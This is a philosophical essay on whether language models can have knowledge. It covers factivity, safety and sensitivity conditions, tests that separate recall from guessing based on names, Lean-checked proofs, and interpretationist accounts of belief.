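Williamson's counterexample is a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house, despite the growing risk of discovery, because he knew when he went in that there was a diamond in it. Suppose that he had only believed this truly. Someone might have told him that there was a diamond under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer. He would have looked under the bed, found nothing and very probably left. Williamson concludes that

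P(searches all night | knew on entering) > P(searches all night | believed truly on entering, but didn't know).

In a companion example, a visitor knocks and nobody answers. If he knows that someone is at home, he will probably take offence. If he merely believes it, he is more likely to decide he was wrong and go away.

Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, reply that Williamson has compared knowledge with the wrong sort of belief. They discuss the visitor, but some invented numbers for the burglar make the same point. Suppose that burglars who know about the diamond search all night in 80% of cases. Of the burglars who believe truly without knowing, half rely on a claim that the search will refute, and they all leave early. The other half persist as often as the knowers do, so the overall figure for true belief without knowledge is 40%. But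 if we compare the knowers only with the burglars whose belief survives the search, both figures are 80%. Magnus and Cohen conclude that "true-belief-that-will-survive-scrutiny" explains the behaviour just as well as knowledge does, and that one can describe such a belief without mentioning knowledge. It might even explain more, since a person can know something on arriving and then forget it.

They also describe a more general reason to doubt that knowledge causes action. Many philosophers think that whatever produces an action must be present in the agent at the time, whereas the truth of a belief usually depends on things outside the agent.

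Logins questions what it means for a belief to survive scrutiny. If it means that the believer is stubborn, such belief can't replace knowledge in these explanations, because many people who know something would stop believing it if they met enough evidence against it. If it means that the belief is connected to the truth well enough to withstand whatever an inquiry turns up, it may just be knowledge. Logins adds that knowledge tends to withstand moderate counter-evidence, so a burglar who knows about the diamond will probably keep looking after he finds the safe empty.

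This reply does not account for beliefs that survive by accident. A burglar who was told about a diamond under the bed might start with the drawers and never reach the bed. He would keep his belief all night without its being knowledge, and he would search just as persistently. Knowledge is still a better guide for predicting the search in advance, because it is often easier to find out what grounds a burglar has than what he will come across in the house.

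Bernard Molyneux changed the story so that someone removes the diamond just before the burglar arrives. The burglar no longer knows that there is a diamond in the house, but he searches exactly as he would have otherwise. Bricker, in *Knowledge as a (non-factive) mental state*, uses a similar case to argue that losing knowledge this way makes no difference to behaviour until the burglar encounters the change. Logins replies that knowledge can explain some all-night searches without explaining all of them. That is fair, but the case still suggests that the truth of the burglar's belief has no additional effect on his actions. Knowledge helps to explain the search because it links what is in his head to what is in the house, and so to the evidence he is likely to find there.

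### How training can make a state factive

The burglar case concerns the effects of knowledge, but the philosopher Jennifer Nagel also asks what causes it. She finds an answer in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems through rewards. In *Knowledge and surprise*, Nagel (2023) describes knowledge as "a special kind of adaptation of the agent to reality" and distinguishes it from information. A screen of white noise is full of information in the technical sense, because nothing shorter than the signal itself can reproduce it, but it has no regularities for anyone to know.

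In reinforcement learning, an agent receives observations, chooses actions and sometimes gets a reward, which is a number, such as points in a game. The reward may come long after the actions that led to it, so the agent keeps an estimate, called a value, of the total long-run reward for taking each action in each situation.

Imagine an agent in a maze where the left-hand path always leads to 10 points, and suppose that its initial value for going left is 2. A simple learning rule moves the value a tenth of the way towards the actual reward each time the agent goes left:

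new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

The value rises from 2 to 2.8, then to 3.52, and continues towards 10. As it approaches 10, the difference in brackets shrinks to zero, and further experience no longer changes the value. If it had started at 15, it would have fallen to 10 in the same way. The agent must also sometimes try paths it currently rates as worse, because otherwise it could never correct a value that was too low.

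Nagel argues that once training has converged on the best policy, the agent's valuations are factive mental states. They are factive because the truth of their contents causes their stable existence, and mental because they guide the agent's choices. In the maze, the agent's valuation of the left-hand path at 10 persists because that path leads to 10 points, and the agent goes left because of that valuation. She concludes that such agents gain knowledge in the epistemologist's sense. They don't need to be curious to do so. The chess program AlphaZero gained its knowledge only from rewards for winning games.

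Choosing the best actions isn't enough for this, however. An agent that overestimated every path by 5 points would still choose the best one, although all its values would be false. Nagel's argument therefore requires the values themselves to have converged to the true ones. Even a true value can become false if someone moves the prize to the right-hand path after training stops, because the agent no longer updates its value for going left.

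*Knowledge possession and knowledge transmission* (Nagel 2023) uses a face-recognition network to show what safety might amount to in a trained system. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Google trained the network, FaceNet, on 200 million photographs of 8 million people. FaceNet turns each photograph into a list of 128 numbers, which gives its position in a space of faces. Training adjusts the network so that photographs of the same person are close together in that space. FaceNet scored 99.63% on a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person, which is better than people do.

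If d is the distance between two points, Nagel's condition for recognising photograph x as a picture of person A is, roughly,

d(x, other photographs of A) < d(x, any photograph of anyone else).

When x meets this condition, a slightly different photograph, with the head turned or the light dimmer, would fall near x and still get the right name, so the network's judgement could not easily have been wrong. Philosophers have struggled to say which possible situations are close enough to matter for safety, but here researchers can measure closeness as a distance.

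However, distances between representations indicate safety only relative to a certain population of faces. Nagel applies the condition to people with suitably distinctive faces, and notes that the points for indistinguishable twins would effectively coincide. Suppose that A has an identical twin whom nobody has ever photographed. The distances between the existing photographs are the same as they would be if there were no twin, but the network could easily mistake the twin for A. The twin is like a fake barn in the next field. We can't learn from the network alone what other faces exist.

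### What if the fact had been different?

Nagel's causal claim suggests a test for language models. Suppose that a model has an internal state with the content *p*, and that *p* is true. The state passes the test if

The state must guide what the model does, and training must have kept it because *p* is true. That means that if *p* had been false, training would have removed the state or never produced it.

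A model's representation of Canberra as the capital of Australia probably meets condition (b). If Australia had chosen a different capital, encyclopedias, news reports and maps would have named that city, and training would have corrected a model that predicted "Canberra".

In the maze, the path itself supplied the reward that corrected the agent's value for it. In pretraining, however, the correction comes from what people have written, so a falsehood that most writers repeat can be as stable as a truth. Suppose every page about a minor painter copies a birth date that one biographer guessed. The model will learn the date and keep it whether or not the guess was right. If it was right, the model has a true state that fails condition (b). Later training on problems whose answers a program can check is closer to the maze, because the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. Training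 on judges' preferences may be further from it, since judges sometimes prefer false replies.

Researchers could carry out part of this test by training one small model on ordinary text and another on the same text with "Sydney" substituted wherever it gives Canberra as Australia's capital, then comparing the two models' hidden states and answers. This would show whether the state depends on the text. To find out whether the text depends on the fact, one has to investigate who wrote it and how they came to do so.

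Condition (b) closely resembles Nozick's sensitivity condition. The answer to a sum could not have been different, so one has to widen the condition to include similar cases, as Williamson and Pritchard do with safety. If training corrects errors across a range of sums, the model has something like the stable capacity for true belief that Kornblith finds in animals.

### Two models with the same weights

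Suppose two possible worlds each contain a language model with exactly the same weights, running on the same software and hardware. Both models receive the same prompt, but *p* is true in only one of the worlds.

1. A model's weights and input determine its hidden states, so the two models have identical hidden states at every layer and position.
2. They therefore give every possible answer the same probability, and any intervention on their hidden states has the same effect on both.
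3. Knowledge is factive, so the model in the world where *p* is false doesn't know *p*.
4. The model in the other world may know *p*. If it does, nothing in its hidden states distinguishes it from a model that doesn't.

It follows that no probe, however good, and no set of questions put to the models could detect the difference. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, makes the corresponding point about people, that someone who knows that it is raining can be in exactly the same total internal state as someone who falsely believes it.

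The same thing can happen to one model on two different days, so the argument doesn't depend on exotic worlds. Suppose a model finishes training while a certain politician is prime minister, and she resigns the next morning. The model's weights and answers stay the same, but it can no longer know that she is in office. Similarly, Bricker points out that everyone who knew Abraham Lincoln was president stopped knowing it when he died, even if the news took days to reach them.

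Bricker, following Martin Smith, regards this as a serious drawback of treating knowledge as a mental state, because nobody stops hoping for something, or being in pain, because of a distant event that has had no effect on them. Logins replies that other mental states do change in this way. A man who regrets that his fishmonger's shopfront is still blue no longer regrets it, strictly speaking, once someone has painted it red. Williamson argues that philosophers already accept something similar about the contents of thoughts. Two people who are internally alike can have thoughts about different species if different animals live around them. He sees no good reason to let the surroundings affect what a thought is about but not whether it counts as knowledge.

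One might try to escape the argument by denying that knowledge is factive. Bricker explores three ways of doing so, without endorsing any of them, and finds that none makes knowledge purely internal:

- Knowledge might require only approximate truth, so that people could know Newton's mechanics. But "Lincoln is president" wasn't even approximately true after he died.
- It might require only enough accuracy for the purpose at hand. But someone who knows the code for her office door would stop knowing it as soon as a colleague changed it, because the old code would no longer get her in.
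- It might require the endorsement of a community. But then a woman ill in bed in a remote settlement would stop knowing that Lincoln was president when her neighbours heard of his death at a meeting she had missed.

Two models with the same weights could differ in each of these ways too, so factivity isn't the only reason we can't identify knowledge from hidden states.

The argument doesn't apply to everything a model might know. Truths of arithmetic hold in every possible world, so no pair of worlds differs over them. Claims about the model's own hidden states are also either true of both models or false of both. The argument also doesn't show that the model in the first world lacks knowledge. It would take an enormous conspiracy for Sydney to be the capital while all the text names Canberra as the capital, so that training produces the same weights. If Sydney had become the capital in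 any ordinary way, the text would have been different. So a model in our world can meet condition (b) even though it has an ignorant duplicate in some very remote world.

A natural kind doesn't need a purely internal marker. Many biologists and philosophers classify organisms partly by their ancestry, and Williamson imagines animals that look just like tigers but aren't tigers, because they evolved separately. Kornblith thinks cases of knowledge form a kind because a reliable capacity produced them, while Nagel thinks they do because their truth sustains them. Researchers can't detect either feature by examining a single hidden state. But both accounts also require an internal state that has the right content and guides behaviour, and researchers can look for that with probes and interventions. Whether everything a model knows also shares one internal signal is a further empirical question,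 and knowledge could be a natural kind even if no such signal exists.

An internal state with the right causal history may still not be enough for knowledge. Li (2021), in *Accidentally True Beliefs and the Williamsonian Mental State of Knowing*, compares Henry, who sees a real barn in fake-barn country, with a second Henry who sees one in normal countryside. If only the second Henry knows, and knowing is a mental state, then they are in different mental states because of barn fronts that neither has looked at. Li doubts that the usual theories can explain this, and suggests that part of the environment may have to count as part of the knower. A follower of Kornblith could reply that both Henrys know, since both have reliable eyesight.

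For a language model, the equivalent of fake-barn country is a topic on which most of the training text is wrong. The model might have learned *p* from one of the few accurate pages, whose author had checked the facts. Anyone who thinks Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn should then doubt that the model knows *p*. To settle the matter, they would have to examine the rest of the training text on that topic as well as that page.

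## Can a model's correct answer fall short of knowledge?

Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock doesn't know the time, and a language model can be right by luck too. Most tests of what models know ignore this possibility. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, describe the usual procedure, which dates from 2019. Researchers take a fact from a database, turn it into a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of Germany is __", and credit the model with knowing the fact if it fills the gap correctly once. But a model that answers "Berlin" here may answer "Hamburg" when the sentence reads "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __".

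### Five definitions for language models

Fierro and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy, restated each as a condition for a language model to know something, and proposed ways to test most of them.

| Definition, and the philosopher they credit | Condition on the model | What a test would measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True belief (Crispin Sartwell) | *p* is true, and the model believes *p*, everything that follows from *p*, and nothing that rules *p* out | Confidence in *p*, in its consequences, and in statements that conflict with it |
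| Justified true belief (Robert Nozick) | *p* is true, the model believes *p*, and the model or its inference is "partially interpretable" | Confidence in *p*, plus training text that states *p* or sound reasoning that leads to it |
| Basic state (Timothy Williamson) | The model's "knowledge bank" includes *p* | The contents of a separate knowledge component, if the model has one |
| Intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | *p* is true, the model believes *p*, and only truthfulness motivates the cause of its belief | Whether *p* came from text that the model can tell is reliable |
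| Predictive success (J. L. Austin) | The model probably meets the true-belief condition for *p* and for its relevant consequences | How many of the relevant consequences the model gets right |

In these definitions, a model believes *p* if it has high confidence in *p* relative to the alternatives, for example that Australia's capital is Canberra rather than Sydney. A sentence's raw probability is an inadequate measure of belief because models assign a fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence.

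Fierro and colleagues applied three of the definitions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed with the statement, but it also answered that platypuses have fur and lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. They concluded that the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals on the true-belief definition, because its answers about eggs imply that they aren't. It does know on the justified-true-belief definition, because it correctly explained, step by step, why platypuses are mammals. It also knows on the predictive definition, because the rule about eggs holds for nearly all mammals.

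The true-belief condition is far too demanding. In standard logic a necessary truth follows from every statement, so a model would have to believe every theorem of mathematics before it could know anything about platypuses, and no person meets that condition either. Sartwell, in the passage the researchers quote, asks only that a belief belong to a system of related beliefs. The contradiction about eggs may also be less serious than it looks. People who say that mammals don't lay eggs often mean that mammals typically don't, just as people say that birds fly while knowing that penguins can't. The researchers could have avoided this ambiguity by asking whether *any* mammals lay eggs.

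The translation of justification has a different problem. An inference is interpretable if people can work out how the model made it, and justified if the model had good grounds. Suppose that researchers show that a model guesses people's birthplaces from their surnames. Its inference is then perfectly interpretable, but the grounds are still poor. The proposed test is better than the definition, since it demands sound reasoning or a training text that plainly states *p*. But a text can state *p* for bad reasons, and an explanation that a model writes on request may have had no part in producing its answer. (Nozick is also an odd choice of philosopher here. His analysis, as Baumann (2008), in *Is Knowledge Safe?*, sets it out, has no justification condition. It requires sensitivity instead, and also that S would believe *p* if *p* were true.)

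*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) comes closer to what philosophers mean by justification by testing whether a model's confidence follows the evidence. Models were confident and accurate when the prompt contained true, relevant evidence, but they responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Irrelevant evidence lowered their confidence, although it should have made no difference. This kind of test covers only evidence in the prompt, but most of a model's grounds for naming Canberra come from its training.

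The "knowledge bank" misrepresents Williamson's view. He takes knowing to be basic, and Wright (2017), in *The Variability of Knows*, describes it on this view as a "cognitive relation", which is a way of being related to a fact rather than a store of facts. Fierro and colleagues even drop the requirement that what is known must be true when they put this definition into formal logic, so the bank could contain the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital. They sensibly advise researchers not to use the definition if it amounts only to being able to state *p*, but this is no reason to reject Williamson's view.

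Their virtue condition fails on an example they use themselves. Zagzebski describes a judge who conducts a scrupulously fair trial and convicts an innocent man on fabricated evidence. Someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man. Zagzebski denies that this is an act of virtue, because the judge's success wasn't due to his good conduct. The translation omits this requirement, and the judge meets every remaining condition, since his belief that the man before him is guilty is true and he formed it only out of concern for the truth.

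The predictive definition is the easiest to use, and Fierro and colleagues think it fits current testing practice best. In the formal version, a model that believes *p* must also believe a relevant consequence of *p* with a probability above a threshold such as 0.95. Testers still have to decide which consequences are relevant, and a few questions about fur and eggs can't show that the probability is above 0.95.

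### What philosophers and computer scientists said

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom about 53 called themselves philosophers and 38 computer scientists. Respondents read an invented story in which forensic and DNA analysis establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. They then rated a statement of each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement).

The virtue definition did best, with 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists choosing 4 or 5. Justified true belief got the same ratings from 47% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists. The groups differed over plain true belief, which 52% of computer scientists accepted and 49% of philosophers rejected by choosing 1 or 2. Most philosophers (60%) also rejected the predictive definition, while computer scientists were split, with 36% against and 31% in favour. Williamson's view did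 worst, with 84% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists rejecting it, but they were rating the knowledge-bank translation rather than his own formulation.

When the survey asked whether language models have knowledge now, 11% of philosophers said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. More people thought that models could have knowledge in theory. Among philosophers, 24% said they could and 33% said they couldn't, and among computer scientists, 55% said they could and 21% said they couldn't. Only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things. Respondents were more divided on whether knowledge should be defined the same way for humans and non-humans. Among philosophers, 33% wanted different definitions and 30% wanted the same one, compared with 44% and 34% of computer scientists, respectively.

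The respondents were a small group of volunteers, recruited mostly through mailing lists, and 11% of the philosophers is about six people. They were also thinking of the models of 2024. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the two groups disagree about models because they define knowledge slightly differently. That can't be the whole explanation, because the virtue definition was popular with both groups. They may also disagree about what goes on inside a model, or about whether a model can aim at truth.

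### A right answer from a surname

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where the children's author was born, or it may have inferred the country from her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use this example to criticise earlier research on how models recall facts. That research used 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Saynova and colleagues found that 510 of those completions probably relied on surface cues, such as names, and that 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact.

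If the model guessed from the name, its answer fails the sensitivity condition. If Lindgren's parents had moved to Oslo before her birth, she could have had the same name, and the model would have given the same answer. The answer also fails the wider version of safety, which covers similar propositions, because guessing from names produces false answers about many other people. The answer still has some justification, since a Swedish name is evidence of a Swedish birthplace, much as the odds are evidence that a lottery ticket will lose.

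Rewording a question won't reliably expose a guess, because a model can guess consistently. Saynova and colleagues asked models about invented people, about whom there was nothing to memorise. They worded each question, such as where a person was born, in several ways. They kept an answer only if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings and a surface cue could account for it. They still collected more than 8,000 such answers from GPT-2 XL.

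A better test changes the cue and leaves the fact alone. Joseph Conrad, for example, was born Józef Korzeniowski, and his pen name sounds English while his original name sounds Polish. Suppose that a model correctly gives the country of birth of 100 people, each of whom also used a second name that suggests a different country. We ask again using the second names. With invented numbers, the result might be:

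- 65 answers stay the same, and so are still correct.
- 25 change to the country that the second name suggests.
- In 10 cases the model doesn't recognise the second name and gives no answer.

So 65 of the 100 correct answers stayed the same, or 72% of the 90 that the test could settle. The original score of 100 out of 100 did not reveal this. The 25 answers that changed depended on the name, although the model may have had some memory of the person that the misleading name overrode. The 10 unanswered cases show little, because a model can know a fact about someone under only one of their names.

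We can also keep the cue while removing the person. Suppose we replace each original name with an invented one of the same origin, and the model gives the same country for 40 of the 100. The difference of 60 percentage points measures how much the model's answers depend on remembering a particular person. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) compares real names with invented control names in a similar way. For public figures, the three models it tested recalled gender more than 99.9% of the time and whether the person was alive 95% to 97% of the time, so lucky guesses are probably a bigger problem with obscure people. The models also reliably matched slightly misspelled names to the intended person, so changing a letter or two isn't enough to prevent recall.

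Current models can pick up the cue. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compared models with a standard statistical method for estimating people's race from surname and location. Gemini 3.0 Flash did as well on surnames missing from the 2010 US census list as on others, which suggests that it generalises from the form of a name. But models don't rely on names in every task. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that replacing English names with Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese ones typically changed accuracy by only about one percentage point when the surrounding text pointed to the fact in question.

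Guessing from a name isn't always a fault. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) argues that a good model should make an educated guess when its training data doesn't contain the answer, for instance by using Enrico Fermi's name to guess, correctly, that he was born in Rome. Such a guess is fine for a user who wants the most probable answer, but someone who mistakes it for a recalled fact will trust it too much.

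### Two errors that cancel

Suppose a chemist was born in 1948 and won a prize in 1990, and a user asks a model how old she was when she won. The model's hidden states represent her birth year as 1950 and the prize year as 1992. The model subtracts the birth year from the prize year and correctly answers 42.

This answer rests on two false premises, so it fails the no-false-premises condition. It also isn't apt in Sosa's sense, since the model got it right only because both dates were wrong by the same amount. Repeating or rewording the question would not reveal the problem. But if we ask how old she was in 2000, the model will answer 50 instead of 52, and if we ask for the two dates, we may see both errors.

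Follow-up questions may not reveal an error, because a model might use one stored birth year when someone asks for it and another in the middle of a calculation. The follow-up answers would then all be correct, and the error would be visible only inside the network. Researchers could train a probe to read the birth year from the hidden states during the calculation, then shift the encoded year by two and see whether the answer also shifts by two.

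*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) also treats correct actions that come with incorrect explanations as the same kind of luck. I think that is too hasty, because a wrong explanation is a sign of luck only if it describes what actually produced the action. People who immediately recognise a friend's voice on the phone know who is calling, even though they give a very poor account of how they recognised it.

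### A source that was right by accident

Suppose a satirical website makes up a story that a government minister keeps bees. Other sites repeat it as fact, and a model learns it from them. As it happens, the minister does keep bees, but has never told anyone.

This model has a stable internal state with the right content and answers consistently in any wording. It might even infer that the minister owns a smoker and a veil. On the predictive definition, it knows that the minister keeps bees. It also passes the proposed test for justified true belief, since its training text states the fact unambiguously. But like the biographer's correct guess of the painter's birth date, the answer fails both Goldman's causal condition and sensitivity, because the website would have published the same joke even if the minister had kept no bees.

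Only the test for virtue examines where the answer came from. Researchers must trace the answer to its training text and show, for example with a probe, that the model can tell reliable text from unreliable. This might rule out an answer learned from the satirical site, but probably not one learned from a normally careful newspaper that copied the story in good faith.

### When the answer comes with a proof

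In the examples so far, the model gave an answer and other people had to find out what it was based on. In mathematics, a model can now give the grounds for its answer too. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the permanent, a number computed from a square table of numbers. The permanent of a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d* is *ad* + *bc*, while its better-known determinant is *ad* − *bc*. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly. Valiant conjectured that no method using only addition and multiplication can find the permanent similarly quickly.

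"Quick" here means that for an *n* × *n* table the number of operations stays below some fixed power of *n*. As Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least

exp(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3))

operations for large *n*, where *c* is a positive constant. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* × log *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows *k* × log *n* for any fixed *k*, no fixed power of *n* is enough.

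Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof and wrote a 70-page paper and a version of about 73,000 lines for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Aaronson considers checking a proof in Lean considerably stricter than what mathematicians normally demand of a journal paper.

Many experts had expected the result for decades. A model trained on their papers could have answered correctly in 2025 that VP and VNP are different, but neither the model nor the experts would have known it. P ≠ NP, the more famous conjecture on which Valiant modelled his, is still believed but not known. Aaronson is 96% confident of it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he has believed it for many years too,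 but that his reason is "not a proof."

A Lean check establishes that the formal statement follows, but people still have to make sure it is the statement they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, though no proof of it would pass. About 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

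Once someone has checked the statement, a mathematician deciding whether to believe the theorem has little reason to ask what went on inside the model. Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, so the mathematician doesn't have to trust the proof's author, and two errors can't cancel out. Sensitivity doesn't help here because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Nozick admitted that it can't apply to truths that could not have been otherwise. Safety works better if we apply it to the practice of believing whatever Lean has checked, since that practice would have rejected a false statement about the determinant.

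But a proof that justifies *our* belief might not justify the model's. A program that prints random text and deletes everything Lean rejects would produce a proof of VP ≠ VNP if it ran for an absurdly long time. We could learn the theorem from that proof, yet nobody would say the program knew it. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between having good grounds available for a belief and holding the belief because of them.

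In practice, nobody finds 73,000 lines of valid proof by chance, so the proof is strong evidence of mathematical ability, much stronger than a correct one-word answer. But the finished proof doesn't show how many failed attempts the checker rejected, and that number partly determines how much of the ability belongs to the model and how much to the checker.

The model also may not retain the proof, because writing it doesn't change the weights. In a new conversation without the proof in its prompt, the same model may well say the problem is open if its training text is older than November 2026. With the proof in its prompt, it may be able to state the theorem and defend each step. So the checked proof establishes the theorem, but to predict what the model will get right later, we also need to know what it has retained.

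### Which kinds of luck can questions expose?

Repeating and rewording a question exposes random guesses. Changing a name exposes guesses based on the name, and asking for the intermediate facts exposes many errors that cancel out. These tests are all behavioural and need no access to the network's internals. But the tester has to suspect the right cue or intermediate step, and there is no complete list of either. Saynova and colleagues admit that their filters for surface cues miss some cases.

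Evidence about mechanism can help with cues that nobody thought of. Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing, which scrambles the model's representation of the subject's name, restores the original internal states one at a time, and records how far the probability of the answer recovers. For facts that the model had probably memorised, the states that mattered most were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. For answers based on cues, no single position stood out. They then trained a small network to sort predictions from these patterns into recalled facts, cue-based answers, guesses and ordinary continuations of text. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, against 25% by chance. This is good evidence that the processes differ, at least in GPT-2 XL and the two Llama 2 models they tested, but the network is too unreliable to settle whether a model knew any one answer.

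Neither method would show that the beekeeping answer was lucky. If the minister had told a reporter about the bees, and the reporter had published the same words, training would have produced the same weights. Asking the model about other stories from the satirical site might raise suspicion. But to find out whether this answer was lucky, we have to trace it to its training text and check whether the writer interviewed the minister or made the story up.

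## Can behaviour alone show that a model knows?

Questioning a model won't reveal whether its belief about the minister's bees came from a reporter or from a joke. But people credit their neighbours with knowledge because of what they say and do, even though questioning a neighbour won't reveal whether her newspaper checked its facts. A defender of behavioural evidence can therefore make the modest claim that behaviour shows whether a model is in a belief-like state that *p*, while finding out whether *p* is true, or true only by luck, requires investigating the world and the training text. Critics deny that behaviour can show even whether the model is in that state.

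### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

According to dispositional accounts, to believe *p* is to tend to act and react in ways that fit *p*. Gilbert Ryle made the idea famous in 1949, and Eric Schwitzgebel has defended a broader version since 2002. On Schwitzgebel's version, someone who believes that Canberra is Australia's capital tends to say so, but also tends to feel surprised on hearing otherwise and to conclude that the federal parliament sits there. Someone with only some of these tendencies is an in-between case, not well described as either believing or not believing it. A language model might be such a case. Testers can check what it says and infers, but they have no agreed way to check whether it feels surprise.

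Interpretationism starts from prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described what he called the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess player can't work out a chess program's next move from its code, but can often predict it by assuming that the program wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. As Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, points out, people take this stance towards gadgets all the time, for example when they say that a phone thinks it is in the car park. Most people regard such talk as shorthand. Interpretationists hold that if it predicts well enough, there is nothing more to having beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, state the view roughly as follows:

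a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well.

A hypothesis explains behaviour well if it is sufficiently simpler than its rivals and predicts accurately in a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. A desire to reach the ground is a poor explanation of an apple's movements because it predicts them less accurately than gravity does and is no simpler. A desire for coffee is a good explanation of why someone buys it, because an explanation in terms of their cells would be vastly more complicated. Thermostats are a harder case. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in 1979 that people can legitimately credit a thermostat with beliefs, but gain little by it because they already understand the device. One could go further and deny that it has any beliefs, since "the heating comes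 on below 18 degrees" is at least as simple as an explanation in terms of them. For a language model, the rival explanation involves billions of weights, so it is a much weaker alternative to an explanation in terms of beliefs.

### A new name for Robespierre

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. Lederman and Mahowald call this view bibliotechnism. It implies that a model's words have meaning only because the people who wrote the training text meant something by theirs, just as a photocopied biography refers to Shakespeare because its author did.

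A sentence that nobody has written before can still get its meaning from human writing. A program that swaps names might turn a sentence about Shakespeare's birth into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because its words and structure come from human writing.

It is harder to explain how a model can refer to someone by a name no human has used for them. Lederman and Mahowald told GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name and state true facts without revealing who it was. The model described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died on the scaffold during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably nothing in the training text uses it for him. Lederman and Mahowald also consider a task in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts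 and describes it using those names. They assume that models can do this and ask what would follow.

Lederman and Mahowald find difficulties with tracing the reference to other human intentions, whether those of the trainers, the developers, the person who wrote the prompt or the reader. For instance, "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if a random text generator had happened to produce the same prompt, even though nobody had asked for anything. They think the appeal to readers is the most promising, but a reader could also make sense of words that the wind had formed in sand, and those words mean nothing. A simpler explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. This also predicts how it will answer further questions about Starlight.

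Lederman and Mahowald don't claim that interpretationism is true, only that anyone who gives it some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs. If *I* is interpretationism and *B* is the claim that the model has beliefs, then

P(*B*) = P(*I*) × P(*B* | *I*) + P(not *I*) × P(*B* | not *I*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives interpretationism a probability of 0.3. If the Starlight example raises their P(*B* | *I*) from 0.2 to 0.6 and leaves P(*B* | not *I*) at 0.1, their confidence that the model has beliefs rises from 0.13 to 0.25. The example would not change the confidence of someone who is certain that interpretationism is false.

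The Starlight example is weaker than it looks, because the name-swapping program could produce most of it from an encyclopedia article about Robespierre, and nobody would credit that program with intentions. The picture task avoids this objection because there is no article to copy. Unexpected questions, such as whether Starlight outlived Danton, also avoid it. A model that answers them correctly is applying what it learned about Robespierre to a name that never appeared alongside those facts, which is good evidence that it hasn't just memorised strings of words.

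### From answering to knowing

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a stronger conclusion. In a passage that *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes, they write that ChatGPT "can know and believe things, desire things, and wonder about things". They treat its behaviour as evidence of mental states, not as what those states consist in. The part of their argument that concerns knowledge goes roughly as follows:

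1. ChatGPT answers questions. This is literally true, not a metaphor.
2. Answering questions implies knowing things, and knowing things implies believing them.
3. So ChatGPT knows and believes things.

Cappelen and Dever reject objections that start from how the network computes, which they call the "Just an X" fallacy. By the same reasoning, people would know nothing, because a brain is just cells exchanging signals. Some critics object that models hallucinate, meaning that they make up false statements. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are fallible too. Other critics list things that models supposedly lack, such as a body or justification for what they say. Cappelen and Dever argue in each case either that models have the thing or that a thinker doesn't need it. They leave consciousness aside.

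Step 2, which infers knowledge from answering, is the weak point, because a quiz contestant can answer a question by guessing. If "answering" just means giving a reply, it doesn't imply knowledge, and if it means replying from knowledge, step 1 assumes what the argument is meant to prove. Cappelen and Dever could say instead that anyone who correctly answers thousands of varied questions must know many of the answers. That is plausible, but then the argument depends on the model's reliability and doesn't show that the model knows any particular answer.

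A person's answer is evidence of belief partly because of what asserting something involves. In 1942, G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves may be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it.

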